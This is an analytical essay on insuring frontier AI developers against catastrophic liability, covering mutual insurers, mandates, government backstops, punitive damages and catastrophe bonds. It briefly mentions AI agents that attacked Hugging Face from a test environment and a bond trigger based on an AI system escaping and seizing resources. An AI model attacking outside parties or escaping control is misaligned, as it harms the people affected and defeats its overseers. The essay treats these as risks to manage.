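A $500 million policy creates little moral hazard for the rich developer and can't improve its incentives much either, because the developer still pays 97.5% of the damages. The poorer developer has 50% more to gain from the safety measure if its premium reflects its care, but nothing extra if it doesn't.

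Most frontier developers could now pay a claim as large as insurers could feasibly cover for one company. Trout used $20 billion as that limit and concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now has $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would cover that sum, although a disaster could also cut off its revenue. Trout had earlier argued that the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers could not pay the damages they owed, and he says the new conclusion surprised him.

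Trout now gives more weight to the race for market share. A developer that stops its chatbot inventing facts will win customers, so competition already rewards that work. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and a startup spending its investors' money quickly may fear falling behind more than a lawsuit that might never come. As evidence, Trout cites reports of rushed safety evaluations, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. These are signs of neglect, but they don't measure how far spending on safety falls short.

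Safety research also benefits competitors. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability alone can't correct for this, because a developer pays for its research while others can use the results. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares an AI insurer to one that covers a whole neighbourhood against fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but the insurer pays fewer claims when fires don't spread.

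Reputation creates a similar problem. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. An AI developer that cuts corners could likewise leave its rivals facing public anger and stricter rules.

Overconfidence could make this worse. The developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, which is another form of the winner's curse. Insurers have reason to be more cautious, because they have paid for other industries' disasters and regulators make them hold capital for bad years. But overconfident companies are the least likely to buy enough insurance, which is one reason Trout wants the law to require it.

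Trout concedes that if insurers only charged accurate premiums, competing developers would face the same trade-offs as before. His case depends on insurers also setting minimum safety standards, refusing to cover developers that don't meet them, and funding research.

### Why Trout prefers a mutual

A general insurer often has little reason to pay for AI safety research, because rival insurers can copy the findings and undercut its prices. It may also charge too little at first, to win customers and collect claims data.

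A specialist insurer that covered several developers would keep more of the benefit and have no stake in which of them won the race. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that they give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, so a few large policies should lead to closer inspection than thousands of small ones.

He expects most from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The owners would save money whenever the mutual prevented an accident, and they would understand one another's technology well enough to notice carelessness. Nuclear operators set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, after Three Mile Island. It insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants, and the inspections affect their premiums.

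The operators already had liability cover from investor-owned insurers when the accident happened, and Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better. This is weak evidence because the accident also frightened the operators and brought tougher regulation. The institute also relied on the regulator. According to Trout, it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI mutual would have no comparable regulator.

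A mutual insurer would also need developers to reveal closely guarded secrets to an organisation that their competitors partly owned. Developers might agree on standards that they all already met. Expelling a careless member would be difficult because, as Trout notes, American antitrust law would not let the mutual exclude developers arbitrarily.

Any liability insurer, whoever owns it, can also save money without preventing harm. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the insurer could pay engineers to find the cause, or pay lawyers to keep the engineers' report out of court. Paying the lawyers may save more if victims have to prove negligence. Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. He favours liability without proof of fault, which would leave less to dispute in court and make preventing accidents more attractive than fighting claims.

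### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers would make the effort for a new and fast-changing technology. In 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to report breaches of personal data, and customers began to sue over the breaches. Insurers began by offering narrow policies that paid the legal costs, partly because the reports gave them some data on how often breaches happened. By 2005 some insurers were advertising cyber policies, but few companies bought them, according to the Daily Journal's *Insuring the Age of AI*.

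Insurers also began to exclude some cyber losses from their ordinary policies in the late 1990s, and a separate cyber market developed in the 2010s, according to CSIS. Older policies still provided a good deal of "silent" cyber cover, meaning that they didn't state whether they covered cyber losses, and several insurers faced unexpected claims in the 2010s. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to make this explicit in each policy, starting with property policies in 2020.

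The American government hoped that cyber insurance would make companies more secure. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than any regulator could. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the market grow.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that almost none of this happened. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had left it switched off on some old accounts. Insurers based most premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security might pay the same as a careless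 competitor.

Price competition helped keep cyber insurers' checks on their customers shallow. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers, who could switch to a competitor. Insurers also learned less from claims than they could have. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court.

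In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far more than insurers had expected. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the insurer may cover both the payment and the lost business. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a security specialist's post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes this as part of a pattern in which insurers misprice cyber cover and often drain their reserves while they learn.

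The cyber insurance market is now profitable, but that doesn't show that customers became safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims, a loss ratio of 50%. If ransomware doubles the claims, the loss ratio rises to 100%. The insurer can bring it back to 50% by doubling its prices, even if no customer improves its security.

Insurance may also encourage criminals. Trout compares ransomware cover with kidnap insurance, which can make someone a more attractive target because kidnappers expect a larger ransom. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning kidnap insurance reduced kidnapping, though insurers in other markets have worked hard to limit the problem. A frontier developer's liability cover is less likely to encourage crime, because a criminal who misuses a model doesn't collect the payout.

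### How far the cyber lesson applies

Schwarcz and Wolff base their argument on the history of the cyber insurance market and on how insurers assess customers. They don't compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones in either article. They make a strong case that cyber premiums seldom rewarded good security, but a weaker one that cyber insurance did nothing to improve security.

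Insurers may have helped in other ways. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout writes that insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, with help from cloud providers, and broadly agree on several safeguards to require. But companies had their own reasons to adopt these safeguards once ransomware became common, so insurers weren't solely responsible for their adoption.

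Insurers can also afford to check frontier developers more thoroughly than small companies. An insurer that collects $24 million from a developer could easily spend $50,000 testing its network, which it couldn't do for a small company paying $20,000. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence about shallow checks therefore applies better to insurance for the thousands of businesses that deploy AI than to a few large policies for its developers.

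Their point about safeguards is harder to answer. They argue that nobody yet agrees on which measures make AI systems safe, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, so even an insurer with a large budget could require the wrong ones. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham (2025) are optimistic that the market will supply AI cover, as it did for earlier kinds of liability. But cyber insurers were eventually able to supply cover without having to find out what made their customers secure.

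### Can a crude price slow a developer down?

Trout replies that premiums can help even if insurers can't judge how carefully a developer works. Premiums based on size or use still rise when a company deploys more AI, which usually brings more risk. A developer that had to pay for the extra risk might expand more slowly, and the industry would have a reason to show that its technology was safe enough to justify lower premiums.

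The argument is sound in principle, but the premium would have to be large enough for a developer to notice. At a premium of 8% of the limit, a $500 million policy costs $40 million a year. If the premium rose in proportion to use, doubling deployment would cost another $40 million, about 0.03% of Anthropic's reported cash and short-term investments. At the same rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.6 billion a year, which might affect a decision. However, OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS.

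The insurer would also have to base the premium on the right measure of activity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test environment, so a premium based on sales or customers' use would not have reflected that risk. A premium based on the computing power used for training and testing might reflect it better.

A crude price also makes careful developers pay for careless ones. If two developers have the same revenue but one has a 0.5% yearly chance of exhausting a $500 million policy and the other 1.5%, their pure premiums should be $2.5 million and $7.5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart would charge both $5 million. The careful developer could respond by buying less cover or spending less on safety.

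### Evidence from tanks, cars and factories

Studies of other kinds of insurance have found both more care and less. Trout reviews many of them.

| What insurers covered | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Oil spills and leaking storage tanks | Insurance reduced harm overall |
| Oil drilling | Requiring insurance improved outcomes |
| Frequent, minor industrial pollution | Insurance sometimes increased harm, or reduced it slightly |
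| Drivers who let their insurer monitor them | They became 30% safer |
| Car accidents in general | Strong evidence of moral hazard |
| Lawsuits against company directors | Insurers often failed to limit misconduct |
| Discrimination claims by employees | Insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits |

The pollution studies support Trout's view that insurance does more good for rare, large accidents than for frequent, small ones. An insurer has more reason to prevent a large loss, and a company has more reason to neglect a danger it has never experienced.

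Underground tanks are also much easier to judge than AI models. If an insurer charges $5,000 a year to cover an old steel tank and $1,000 for a modern one, the owner of an old tank can save $4,000 a year in premiums by replacing it. The insurer can check a tank's age and material in an afternoon, and there are enough tanks for it to learn which kinds leak. A frontier developer's insurer would have no list of safeguards with known effects, so it couldn't tie discounts to lower risk as reliably.

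The result for drivers has a similar limit. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, but those who accepted it also drove more safely afterward. Their insurer could count hard braking on every trip and reward a change within months, while an insurer of AI developers might wait decades to learn whether a developer's precautions had prevented a catastrophe.

Trout offers a broader example from American factories. States made employers responsible for workers' injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices were improving at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the fall insurers caused. Everyone knew who had to pay for an injury, and the same clarity would help an AI insurer.

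Factory insurers could also study a steady supply of injuries. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make AI companies report incidents and safeguards, and Trout agrees. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards. In cybersecurity, Congress didn't pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California passed its first law on data breaches.

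## What would mandatory insurance for frontier developers require?

Frontier developers can't buy billions of dollars of liability cover today, and those that most underestimate the danger are the least likely to want it. Several proposals would therefore make cover compulsory or have the government provide the cover that insurers won't.

Compulsory liability insurance is common elsewhere. Massachusetts required it of drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that have no cover for spills and collisions. In 2012, as CSIS recounts, the United States and its European allies used that rule against Iran by cutting off insurance for ships carrying its oil, and Iran's exports plummeted. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance that nobody sells would stop their work in much the same way, so a workable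 mandate has to create a supply of insurance as well as demand for it.

### Trout's two mandates

In 2024 Trout proposed special liability rules for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the things harmed, such as critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the companies that used its model. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

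Trout would set the liability cap well above what a developer could pay. He suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. But he doesn't say how much insurance they should carry, which would matter more to victims than the cap. If a developer has $10 billion in assets and a $500 million policy, the victims of a $50 billion disaster get at most $10.5 billion, however high the cap is.

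Trout's 2025 plan would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure against specific catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Their policies could not exclude critical infrastructure failure; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; or systemic risks from widely used AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a developer's own captive insurer would not satisfy the law.

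He contrasts this with a weaker mandate, under which many developers and deployers would each carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. He expects that insurers would compete to sell it and then mostly wait for claims instead of studying the risk. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure through their captives. Such a law might be easier to pass, but it would add almost nothing to the cover available after a disaster.

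The stronger mandate has the opposite problem. Trout expects the supply of insurance to fail much past $500 million, a quarter of the limit he wants. He would fill the gap with a mutual owned by the developers. If they didn't form one, the government could threaten them with a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers have to share a risk that the ordinary market won't cover. He expects a mutual to charge less, because it returns any surplus to its members. (Trout's employer, an AI insurer, could gain from compulsory cover, though this plan would give the largest policies to a mutual or a pool.)

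A mutual would pay claims with AI developers' money, while a compulsory pool would use money from insurers outside the AI industry. Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover and own a mutual in equal shares. If one of them has a full loss, each member pays $400 million. If 50 insurers shared the same policies equally through a compulsory pool, each would pay $40 million for that loss. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation from the pool if the disaster also ruined AI companies. The mutual would probably understand the risk better, since developers could lend it their engineers.

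A mutual could also buy reinsurance to bring in some outside money. In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues consider help from traditional insurers and reinsurers critical, but don't expect them to supply most of the capacity.

Either body would probably be the only seller of this cover, so the liability rules matter more. Courts that apply a negligence standard tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. If normal practice is lax, a monopoly insurer pays fewer claims and has less reason to fund research that would raise the standard. Trout acknowledges this danger and favours strict liability as the remedy. A legislature that adopted his 2025 mandate without the strict liability in his 2024 plan might end up with an insurer that opposed better safeguards.

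### What happens above $2 billion?

A $2 billion policy would pay for only a small part of a large disaster. Trout and colleagues outline layered cover for frontier developers, in which traditional insurers take the first losses, the industry takes more through a mutual, and the government takes the rest. They think private markets could bear a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. If the developer responsible for a disaster couldn't pay all it owed, the law could also make the other developers pay the remainder.

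CSIS recommends a similar federal backstop. It describes the coalition's AI scheme as roughly $500 million in private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the coalition's $500 million figure is for nuclear insurance, where the industry's second layer was then about $13 billion, and the coalition labels the proportions of its own AI tower as illustrative. Neither calculates how large the AI layers should be. The two reports are also not fully independent, because Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper and employs one of the coalition's authors.

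CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. An incident database and a national map of AI exclusions would come first, to establish which losses are uninsurable. CSIS warns that without this information, Congress would be authorising a backstop "in the dark".

Trout and colleagues are more worried about waiting. They put the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. They blame most of the rest on public fear and say that insurers' sudden retreat made it worse. Their argument is more convincing for catastrophes, because an incident database would fill with chatbot errors and near misses. Congress might not get data on catastrophic losses until a catastrophe happened. It could write the definitions and the order of payment now and set the amounts later.

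*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly against disasters that private insurers could never cover, and charge the developers a fee for each large training run.

| Plan | Who takes part | What it covers | Private limit | Who provides the cover | Who pays above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 liability plan | Frontier developers | Critical AI occurrences | Not stated | Pooled insurers or a mutual | The developer, up to a cap |
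| Trout, 2025 mandate | A few frontier developers | Specific catastrophic risks | $2 billion or more | A mutual or a compulsory pool | The developer, while it has money |
| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers | Catastrophes, up to societal scale | Illustrative only | Insurers, a mutual and investors | The government |
| CSIS | Insurers and the AI industry | Correlated catastrophic losses | $500 million, then tens of billions | Insurers, then an industry pool | The federal government |
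| Trout, 2024 government programme | Developers above a computing threshold | Uninsurable disasters | None | The government | Nobody |

### A $20 billion loss, layer by layer

No single plan is detailed enough to trace a loss through, so this example combines several plans. Five developers take part. Each pays the first $100 million of any loss itself, buys $400 million of cover from ordinary insurers, and has a policy with the developers' mutual for the next $1.5 billion. Above that $2 billion total, all five contribute equally to a $13 billion fund, but only after a disaster. The $13 billion figure is taken from nuclear insurance. The government pays anything over $15 billion.

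Attackers then use one developer's model to shut down hospitals and power stations, and a court orders the developer to pay $20 billion. The table also shows what would happen with a smaller and a larger loss.

| Who pays | $1 billion loss | $20 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's retention | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Ordinary insurers | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
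| The developers' mutual | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| All five developers, after the event | $0 | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| The government | $0 | $5 billion | $85 billion |

Of the $20 billion loss, the AI industry would pay 73%, the government 25% and ordinary insurers only 2%. Insurers would still do useful work, such as inspecting developers and handling claims.

Each developer owes $2.6 billion to the fund, including the four whose models had nothing to do with the attack. If the fifth is bankrupt, the others owe $3.25 billion each. A developer paying $400 million a year would need six and a half years to pay $2.6 billion, so someone would have to advance the money to victims. Without the upper layers, the developer would have only the $2 billion policy and would owe the remaining $18 billion itself. If it could raise only $5 billion of that, the victims would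 get $7 billion in all.

Taxpayers' share rises quickly with the size of the disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation can shift losses to the public while companies keep the profits, and it reports that few scholars want the state to underwrite such schemes entirely. In the example, this objection doesn't apply to a $1 billion loss but applies strongly to a $100 billion one, where the government pays 85%. The paper also describes another possible layer, taken from nuclear law, in which governments guarantee one another's funds. That would spread the $85 billion across several countries' taxpayers but leave the AI industry's share unchanged.

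Trout and colleagues argue that governments end up helping after disasters anyway. A government that commits to this in advance can ask developers for concessions in return, such as better security, more openness or a yearly contribution. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack networks, which private testers can't produce. The bargain makes sense, but the government has to set its terms before a disaster, because afterward it will have to pay whether or not developers met them.

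### Who sets the price when nobody can refuse?

An insurer that doubts its estimate can normally decline to sell, and a customer who thinks the price is too high can decline to buy. A mandate removes the customer's choice, and a compulsory pool also removes the insurer's. Someone else then has to set the price, with no better data than the insurer and customer had.

At 8% of the limit, $2 billion of cover costs $160 million a year. If the yearly chance of a full loss is 0.5%, the pure premium is $10 million, and if the chance is 5%, it is $100 million. The overall premium level matters less in a mutual, because any excess eventually returns to the developers that paid it. But the mutual still has to decide how much each member pays. If five members each pay $160 million and one of them accounts for half of the risk, the other four are subsidising it. Every member would therefore have a reason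 to argue that its own models are safer than the others'.

If a compulsory pool charged too much, the insurers would keep the excess, and developers could not buy coverage elsewhere. In his 2024 plan, Trout suggests that the government could regulate a monopoly's premiums or encourage a mutual. A regulator would face the same range of $10 million to $100 million, so it might do better to require refunds after some years without claims, like those American Nuclear Insurers gives.

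The fund above the mutual avoids this problem, as in nuclear insurance, but it gives developers no yearly bill that falls when they take more care. The free federal layer gives them even less incentive to take care. CSIS argues that if optimists about the AI insurance market are right, its backstop will never be used and will cost nothing. But the government's promise to pay has value even in years when the government pays nothing. If the government has a 0.5% chance each year of having to pay an average of $20 billion, the promise is worth $100 million a year to the industry.

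Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose improving the estimates by running an AI catastrophe version of the US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise. The Treasury can make nearly all relevant insurers take part, and the response rate has been at least 90%. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, by one estimate, compared with 57 firms in the Lloyd's scenario exercises in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

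An AI version would be well worth that money, but mostly for the upper layers. Congress could use insurers' loss estimates to judge whether a $13 billion fund is far too small. The estimates would help much less in pricing the first $2 billion, because that price depends mainly on how often losses occur.

### What would count as a catastrophe?

When the drug company Merck lost data and production to the NotPetya malware in 2017, its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. The two sides settled the roughly $1.4 billion dispute in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it. CSIS concludes from the case that Congress should define an AI catastrophe in advance. The law would specify the category of model failure, the total loss that activates the backstop and the official who certifies the event.

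Each of those definitions would create disputes. "Failure" fits the attack on the hospitals poorly, because the model may have worked perfectly and done what the attackers asked. If the law covered only malfunctions, the backstop would exclude one of the main routes to a catastrophe. A definition based on harm would include such attacks, as long as someone could show that an AI model contributed to the harm. The choice of official also matters, because the Treasury Secretary has never certified an attack under the terrorism programme.

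A loss threshold also gives people a reason to argue over the total. Suppose strict and exclusive liability applies only to events that cost more than $1 billion. If the damage comes to $980 million, victims have to prove that someone was careless, and they can sue the hospital's software supplier. At $1.02 billion, they don't have to prove fault, but they can sue only the developer. The supplier would therefore want a high estimate of the damage and the developer a low one. Trout and colleagues note that under exclusive liability the developer can usually still recover money from others through its contracts, so the supplier might have to pay anyway.

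Under the 2024 liability plan, critical AI occurrences also include events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, which complicates the plan further. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might qualify because of the type of failure, although the damage was small. Strict liability would then help Hugging Face recover its actual losses, which would be far below a $2 billion limit. The information from such an event might be worth more to the developer's insurer than the claim it paid. But the insurer would need to know soon whether the event counted as a critical AI occurrence, and a court could take years to decide how close it came to causing a catastrophe.

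Trout's 2025 mandate is less exposed to these disputes because its policies would name the catastrophic risks they cover and could not exclude the ones insurers usually exclude. An insurer could still deny that a named risk caused a particular loss. But if one mutual or pool covered all frontier developers, their policies would share the same wording, and one court ruling would settle the question for all of them.

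### Could smaller developers afford it?

A $160 million premium would take 0.3% of a developer's yearly revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but 32% if it were $500 million. A flat mandate could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Those companies would also own the mutual, so they would have some influence over the terms on which a newcomer could join.

Trout would limit the mandate to developers at the very frontier and suggests that, if it reached smaller ones, the required cover could rise with their activity. He also argues against captive insurers on competition grounds, because if the largest developers could insure themselves, smaller ones would have to find cover in a market that barely exists. In his 2024 plan he was less concerned about barriers to entry, partly because other scholars expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. That is a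 weak answer, because an industry's tendency towards monopoly doesn't justify a law that strengthens it.

Scaling the required cover to revenue makes insurance more affordable for small developers but can leave too little to compensate victims. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue must carry $2 billion of cover, one with $500 million in revenue would need only $20 million. Yet criminals could do as much damage with the smaller company's model if the two models were equally capable. The required limit should therefore depend on what a model can do, while the company's revenue could determine who helps pay the premium. The other members of the mutual could pay part of a small developer's premium, though they would then be subsidising a competitor.

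Trout's government programme comes closer to measuring capability. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are. A small company that reached the frontier with efficient methods and few chips would still have to take part. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the government would have to keep revising the efficiency factor.

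### Losses that leave nobody to pay or sue

The damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any developer, insurer or government could pay. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes, and concluded that conventional private insurance can't cover some of the threats. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but think that covering smaller risks with the same causes might help control the risk of extinction. Because compensation can't be the aim for the largest losses, the remaining purpose of charging developers is to make them more careful beforehand.

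In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts do this through punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual loss. When a developer causes a harm that courts can compensate, and the same conduct also risked one that they can't, it would pay for both. In simplified form,

extra damages = chance of the uninsurable disaster × its cost ÷ chance of the smaller accident.

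Suppose a developer's careless testing creates a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which no court could ever charge it for. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million a year. To cover that risk, the developer would pay extra damages when the smaller accident happened. These would be $10 million divided by 1%, or $1 billion, bringing the total to $1.1 billion. On average, the developer would pay the extra $1 billion once in 100 years, which equals the disaster's expected cost of $10 million a year. If only half of such accidents led to a successful lawsuit, the extra damages would have to double.

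The idea fits well with compulsory insurance, because an insurer that might owe $1.1 billion instead of $100 million would examine the developer's testing much more closely. It also makes the price harder to estimate, because the insurer would have to predict what probability a jury will assign to a disaster that didn't happen. A jury that put the probability at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion. Other scholars want to limit or bar punitive damages in AI cases, partly to keep the liability insurable.

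Trout raises four objections to Weil's plan. It would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable smaller accidents might be hard to find. Courts' estimates would vary widely, and developers might respond to such an unclear signal by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. The possible shortage of smaller accidents is the most serious objection for pricing catastrophic risk, because the plan charges developers nothing for a disaster that comes without an earlier warning.

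Under Trout's own programme, the developer would pay before each training run. With the same figures and one run a year, it would pay $10 million every year whether or not anything went wrong. He prefers this because a certain bill is harder to ignore than a possible lawsuit. The government would estimate the cost of each disaster and take the probability from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers.

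Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout proposes rewarding answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Suppose 30% of experts think the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the panel predicted on average that only 15% would. That answer is more common than predicted, and the main part of its score is ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. The opposite answer, given by 70% when the panel predicted 85%, scores −0.19. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

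The method gives experts a reason to be honest only if they expect most of the others to be honest too. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. He would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. But the scoring system can't detect when honest experts all underestimate a danger for the same reason. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

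He would return some of the money to the industry for safety research, through a formula that favours projects with broad support. The government would top up private contributions until the total equals the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. A project that receives $1 million from each of five developers would get another $20 million from the government, while one that receives $5 million from a single developer would get nothing more. Developers could therefore support research that helps all of them without paying most of the cost, though they might collude to attract larger subsidies.

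For human extinction, the fee depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a cost of $80 quadrillion. At a probability of 1 in 100,000 per training run, the fee would be $800 billion, which would amount to a ban. At one in a billion, it would be $80 million. Expert estimates of some AI risks differ by more than this factor of 10,000, so by choosing a probability, the government would in practice be deciding whether to allow the training run. It should make that decision openly, through a licence or a safety rule, and charge the fee only for disasters whose probability experts can at least narrow down.

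### What legislators have proposed

CSIS surveyed the main American AI bills of 2026 and describes none of them as requiring frontier developers to buy insurance. The survey ends around August and focuses on verification and reporting, so it doesn't rule out a proposal elsewhere or later in the year.

The closest federal text to an insurance mandate is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of both parties released in June. It would require companies that develop cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed verification organisation, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. An insurance mandate could cover the same developers and rely on the same inspections. The draft would also block states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which might prevent them from introducing their own insurance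 mandates.

Illinois and New York already require frontier developers to have outside audits, and Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027. Bills in Ohio and California would give verified systems some protection from lawsuits. Under the Ohio bill, a victim could overcome that protection only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct such as deceiving the verifier.

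Such protection conflicts with the strict liability that Trout wants alongside a mandate. If the Ohio bill became law, a developer with a verified model would seldom owe damages for the harms the verification covers. A $2 billion policy would be cheap and easy to buy, but most victims of a disaster would have no claim on it.

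## Can bonds put a price on extreme AI risk?

Under mandatory insurance plans, private money runs short at about $500 million per developer, and two kinds of bond might provide more. A catastrophe bond raises money from investors, who lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. An assurance bond makes the developer set aside its own money or buy a guarantee, as mining companies do to cover the cost of restoring land. Investors in a catastrophe bond need to know how likely the disaster is, while a regulator requiring an assurance bond mainly needs to know how much the disaster would cost.

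### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a frontier developer wants $500 million of protection for three years:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for this bond.
2. Investors pay the vehicle $500 million, which it keeps in safe assets such as a US Treasury money market fund.
3. Each year the investors receive the interest on those assets plus a spread, which the developer pays. The spread is equivalent to an insurance premium.
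4. If the disaster happens, the vehicle pays for the losses and the investors lose that amount.
5. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back after three years.

Insurers and reinsurers normally sponsor these bonds, mostly to cover storms and earthquakes. Investors had $65.6 billion in them at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

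The bond's terms define the disaster with a trigger. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses, an industry loss trigger on the losses of all insurers together, and a parametric trigger on a measurement such as wind speed. These three triggers accounted for 81%, 15% and 3% of the bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, respectively. Parametric bonds can pay quickly, but they carry basis risk, the risk that the payment won't match the loss. If a bond pays only when a particular weather station records winds of 130 miles an hour, the sponsor gets nothing from a storm that reaches 125 there and destroys houses nearby.

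Investors compare bonds by their multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected yearly loss. If the expected loss is 2% of the money invested and the multiple is three, the spread is 6%, and the developer pays $30 million a year for $500 million of protection. This price can halve in three years without any change in the risk, because the multiple changes. Artemis puts the average multiple in the second quarter of 2023 at 4.82, which would have made the same protection cost about $48 million a year. In the same quarter of 2026 the average was 2.29, which would lower the spread to about 4.6% and the yearly cost to about $23 million.

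### The AI Frontiers proposal

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that frontier developers sponsor such bonds and suggest that regulators could require them. Weil also devised the punitive damages plan described earlier. According to AI Frontiers, Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk. He could therefore gain from a market that needs such estimates.

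AI Frontiers gives an expected loss of 2% a year and a spread of 10 to 14%. It calculates the spread by multiplying the expected loss by four to six, then adding the expected loss to the result. Artemis divides the whole spread by the expected loss, which gives multiples of five to seven.

The proposed size is based on what developers might be willing to pay. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million at those spreads, or about $1.1 billion at the average multiple for today's catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. None of these figures depends on how much damage an AI disaster would do. If the five developers shared one fund, a disaster caused by one could leave the other four without cover.

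Each developer would also pay a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The index could draw on evaluations by organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. If the surcharge ranged from zero to four percentage points, a developer with $100 million of cover could save at most $4 million a year by improving its score. Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend far more than that, hundreds of millions of dollars a year, on safety research and compliance. Investors would also have to translate the score into a probability, and nobody knows whether a developer that scores 90 is half as dangerous as one that scores 80.

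The disclosures might do more good than the surcharge. Reti and Weil want developers to publish measurements of their risks and submit to outside audits before investors buy the bonds, and insurers could use the same information.

They also discuss several triggers, each with a different weakness.

| Trigger | When an AI bond would pay | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay more than a set amount | Victims and investors could wait years |
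| Measured event | An AI system gains access to resources above a set threshold | It could pay after a harmless escape, and pay nothing after criminals misuse a model |
| Industry losses | AI losses across all developers exceed a set total | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

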